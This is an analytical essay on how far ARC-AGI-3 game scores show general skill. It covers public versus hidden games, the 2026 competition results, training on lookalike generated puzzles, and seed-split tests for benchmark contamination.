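Anyone can study the public games, so scores on them are nearly useless as evidence of general skill. The foundation published a program that replays recorded human games, and reports that it scores 100% on every public game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three systems with developer-reported scores of 99% or more on the public games. Two of them, Tycho and baseline1, write a program that models each game and use it to plan. This strategy is general, but public scores don't show how well it works on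 games the developers haven't seen.

Systems entered in the foundation's 2026 competition played games hidden from their developers. They ran offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the leaderboard shown during the competition. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files for later use. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so it had to learn about each game by playing it.

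Developers had prepared these systems for the format, and a general model's score is supposed to exclude such preparation. The competition therefore shows that a method designed for unfamiliar grid games can work on new ones, but it does not show how well the same system would do at other work.

In an earlier experiment, such preparation transferred unevenly. The foundation hired researchers to build software around existing models using three public games, then tested it on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of *tr87*, but the score stayed at 0% in *bp35*. Neither game was among the original three, so the software did transfer to *tr87*, although the foundation concludes that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones.

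### Abstract games and useful work

The games' simplicity makes them easy to control but limits how well they predict performance on other work. An agent that succeeds at them may still struggle with an untidy spreadsheet or a customer who changes their mind. ARC Prize responds in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games isolate abstract reasoning and require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt, as real tasks do. It accepts that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

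The reply is plausible, but even if the games and real work make similar demands, a game score may not predict success at work. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, when ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 at 7.8%, so the games clearly hadn't measured everything it could do. Researchers could compare models released at about the same time to see whether the game scores predict performance on unfamiliar jobs better than ordinary benchmarks do.

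Part of the difficulty may come from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026), a text-based test of discovering a game's rules, converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the semi-private games at launch, completed every level of all five. The comparison is rough because the public games are easier and the text versions could not reproduce all of the spatial logic. Still, it suggests that some low scores reflected trouble with seeing and spatial reasoning more than an inability to discover rules.

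### Learning the format or the generator

Practice on the public games can also help with private ones. A model could learn that the first level is a tutorial, that later levels combine earlier ideas and that it is worth testing each key once. This makes the format more familiar even if every private game has new rules. To limit this, the foundation keeps public scores off its official leaderboard and gives the private games different mechanics. Developers then can't prepare for particular private games, but they can still train on the format.

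A more ambitious developer could practise on a whole range of similar tasks. The foundation describes how this might have happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier benchmarks, in which a system infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids:

1. A model invents many new puzzles in the same style.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
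4. The improved model repeats the process, which can produce millions of puzzles.

Every test puzzle may then be new but still closely resemble something the model has practised. Procgen is a small-scale example, because agents that practised on enough levels did well on any level from the same generator.

The foundation cites a record of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning as evidence that models have trained on ARC material. The model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or give the colours the numbers stood for. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that it had trained on millions of artificial ones, since the colour code also appears in public descriptions of the benchmark.

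Developers could build similar collections of ARC-AGI-3 games, and the foundation can't inspect what companies train on. The high scores of late 2026 could therefore come partly from practice on lookalike games. A model that practiced this way would still need a broader skill than knowing particular games, because it has to discover the rules of each private game. But its score would be weaker evidence that it could do equally well in a completely different setting.

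### Public and fresh private seeds

Researchers can check whether a model has learned the published instances of a benchmark that generates tasks from random seeds. They publish the instances from one group of seeds and keep another group secret, using the same templates and difficulty settings for both. After a new model has had a chance to train on the published group, they test it on both. A clearly higher score on the published group suggests that the model learned from those instances. With 100 independent instances per group and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

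Equal scores don't rule out practice on the generator, because such practice would raise scores on both groups. Detecting it requires a third group from new templates. The table shows how to read three invented sets of results, assuming the groups are equally difficult for a model with no relevant practice.

| Public seeds | Fresh seeds, same templates | New templates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
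| 80% | 60% | 60% | The model learned some public instances |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | Part of the skill is specific to the templates |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | The skill transfers to the new templates |

Comparing public and private scores is less informative for ARC-AGI-3 because its private games are harder, so a lower private score would not prove that a model had memorised the public games. Scores near 100% on the private games do show that success is not confined to the public ones. To test whether a model had practised on similar games, researchers would need games in a different format, designed after the model's training had ended and tested on people for difficulty. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.
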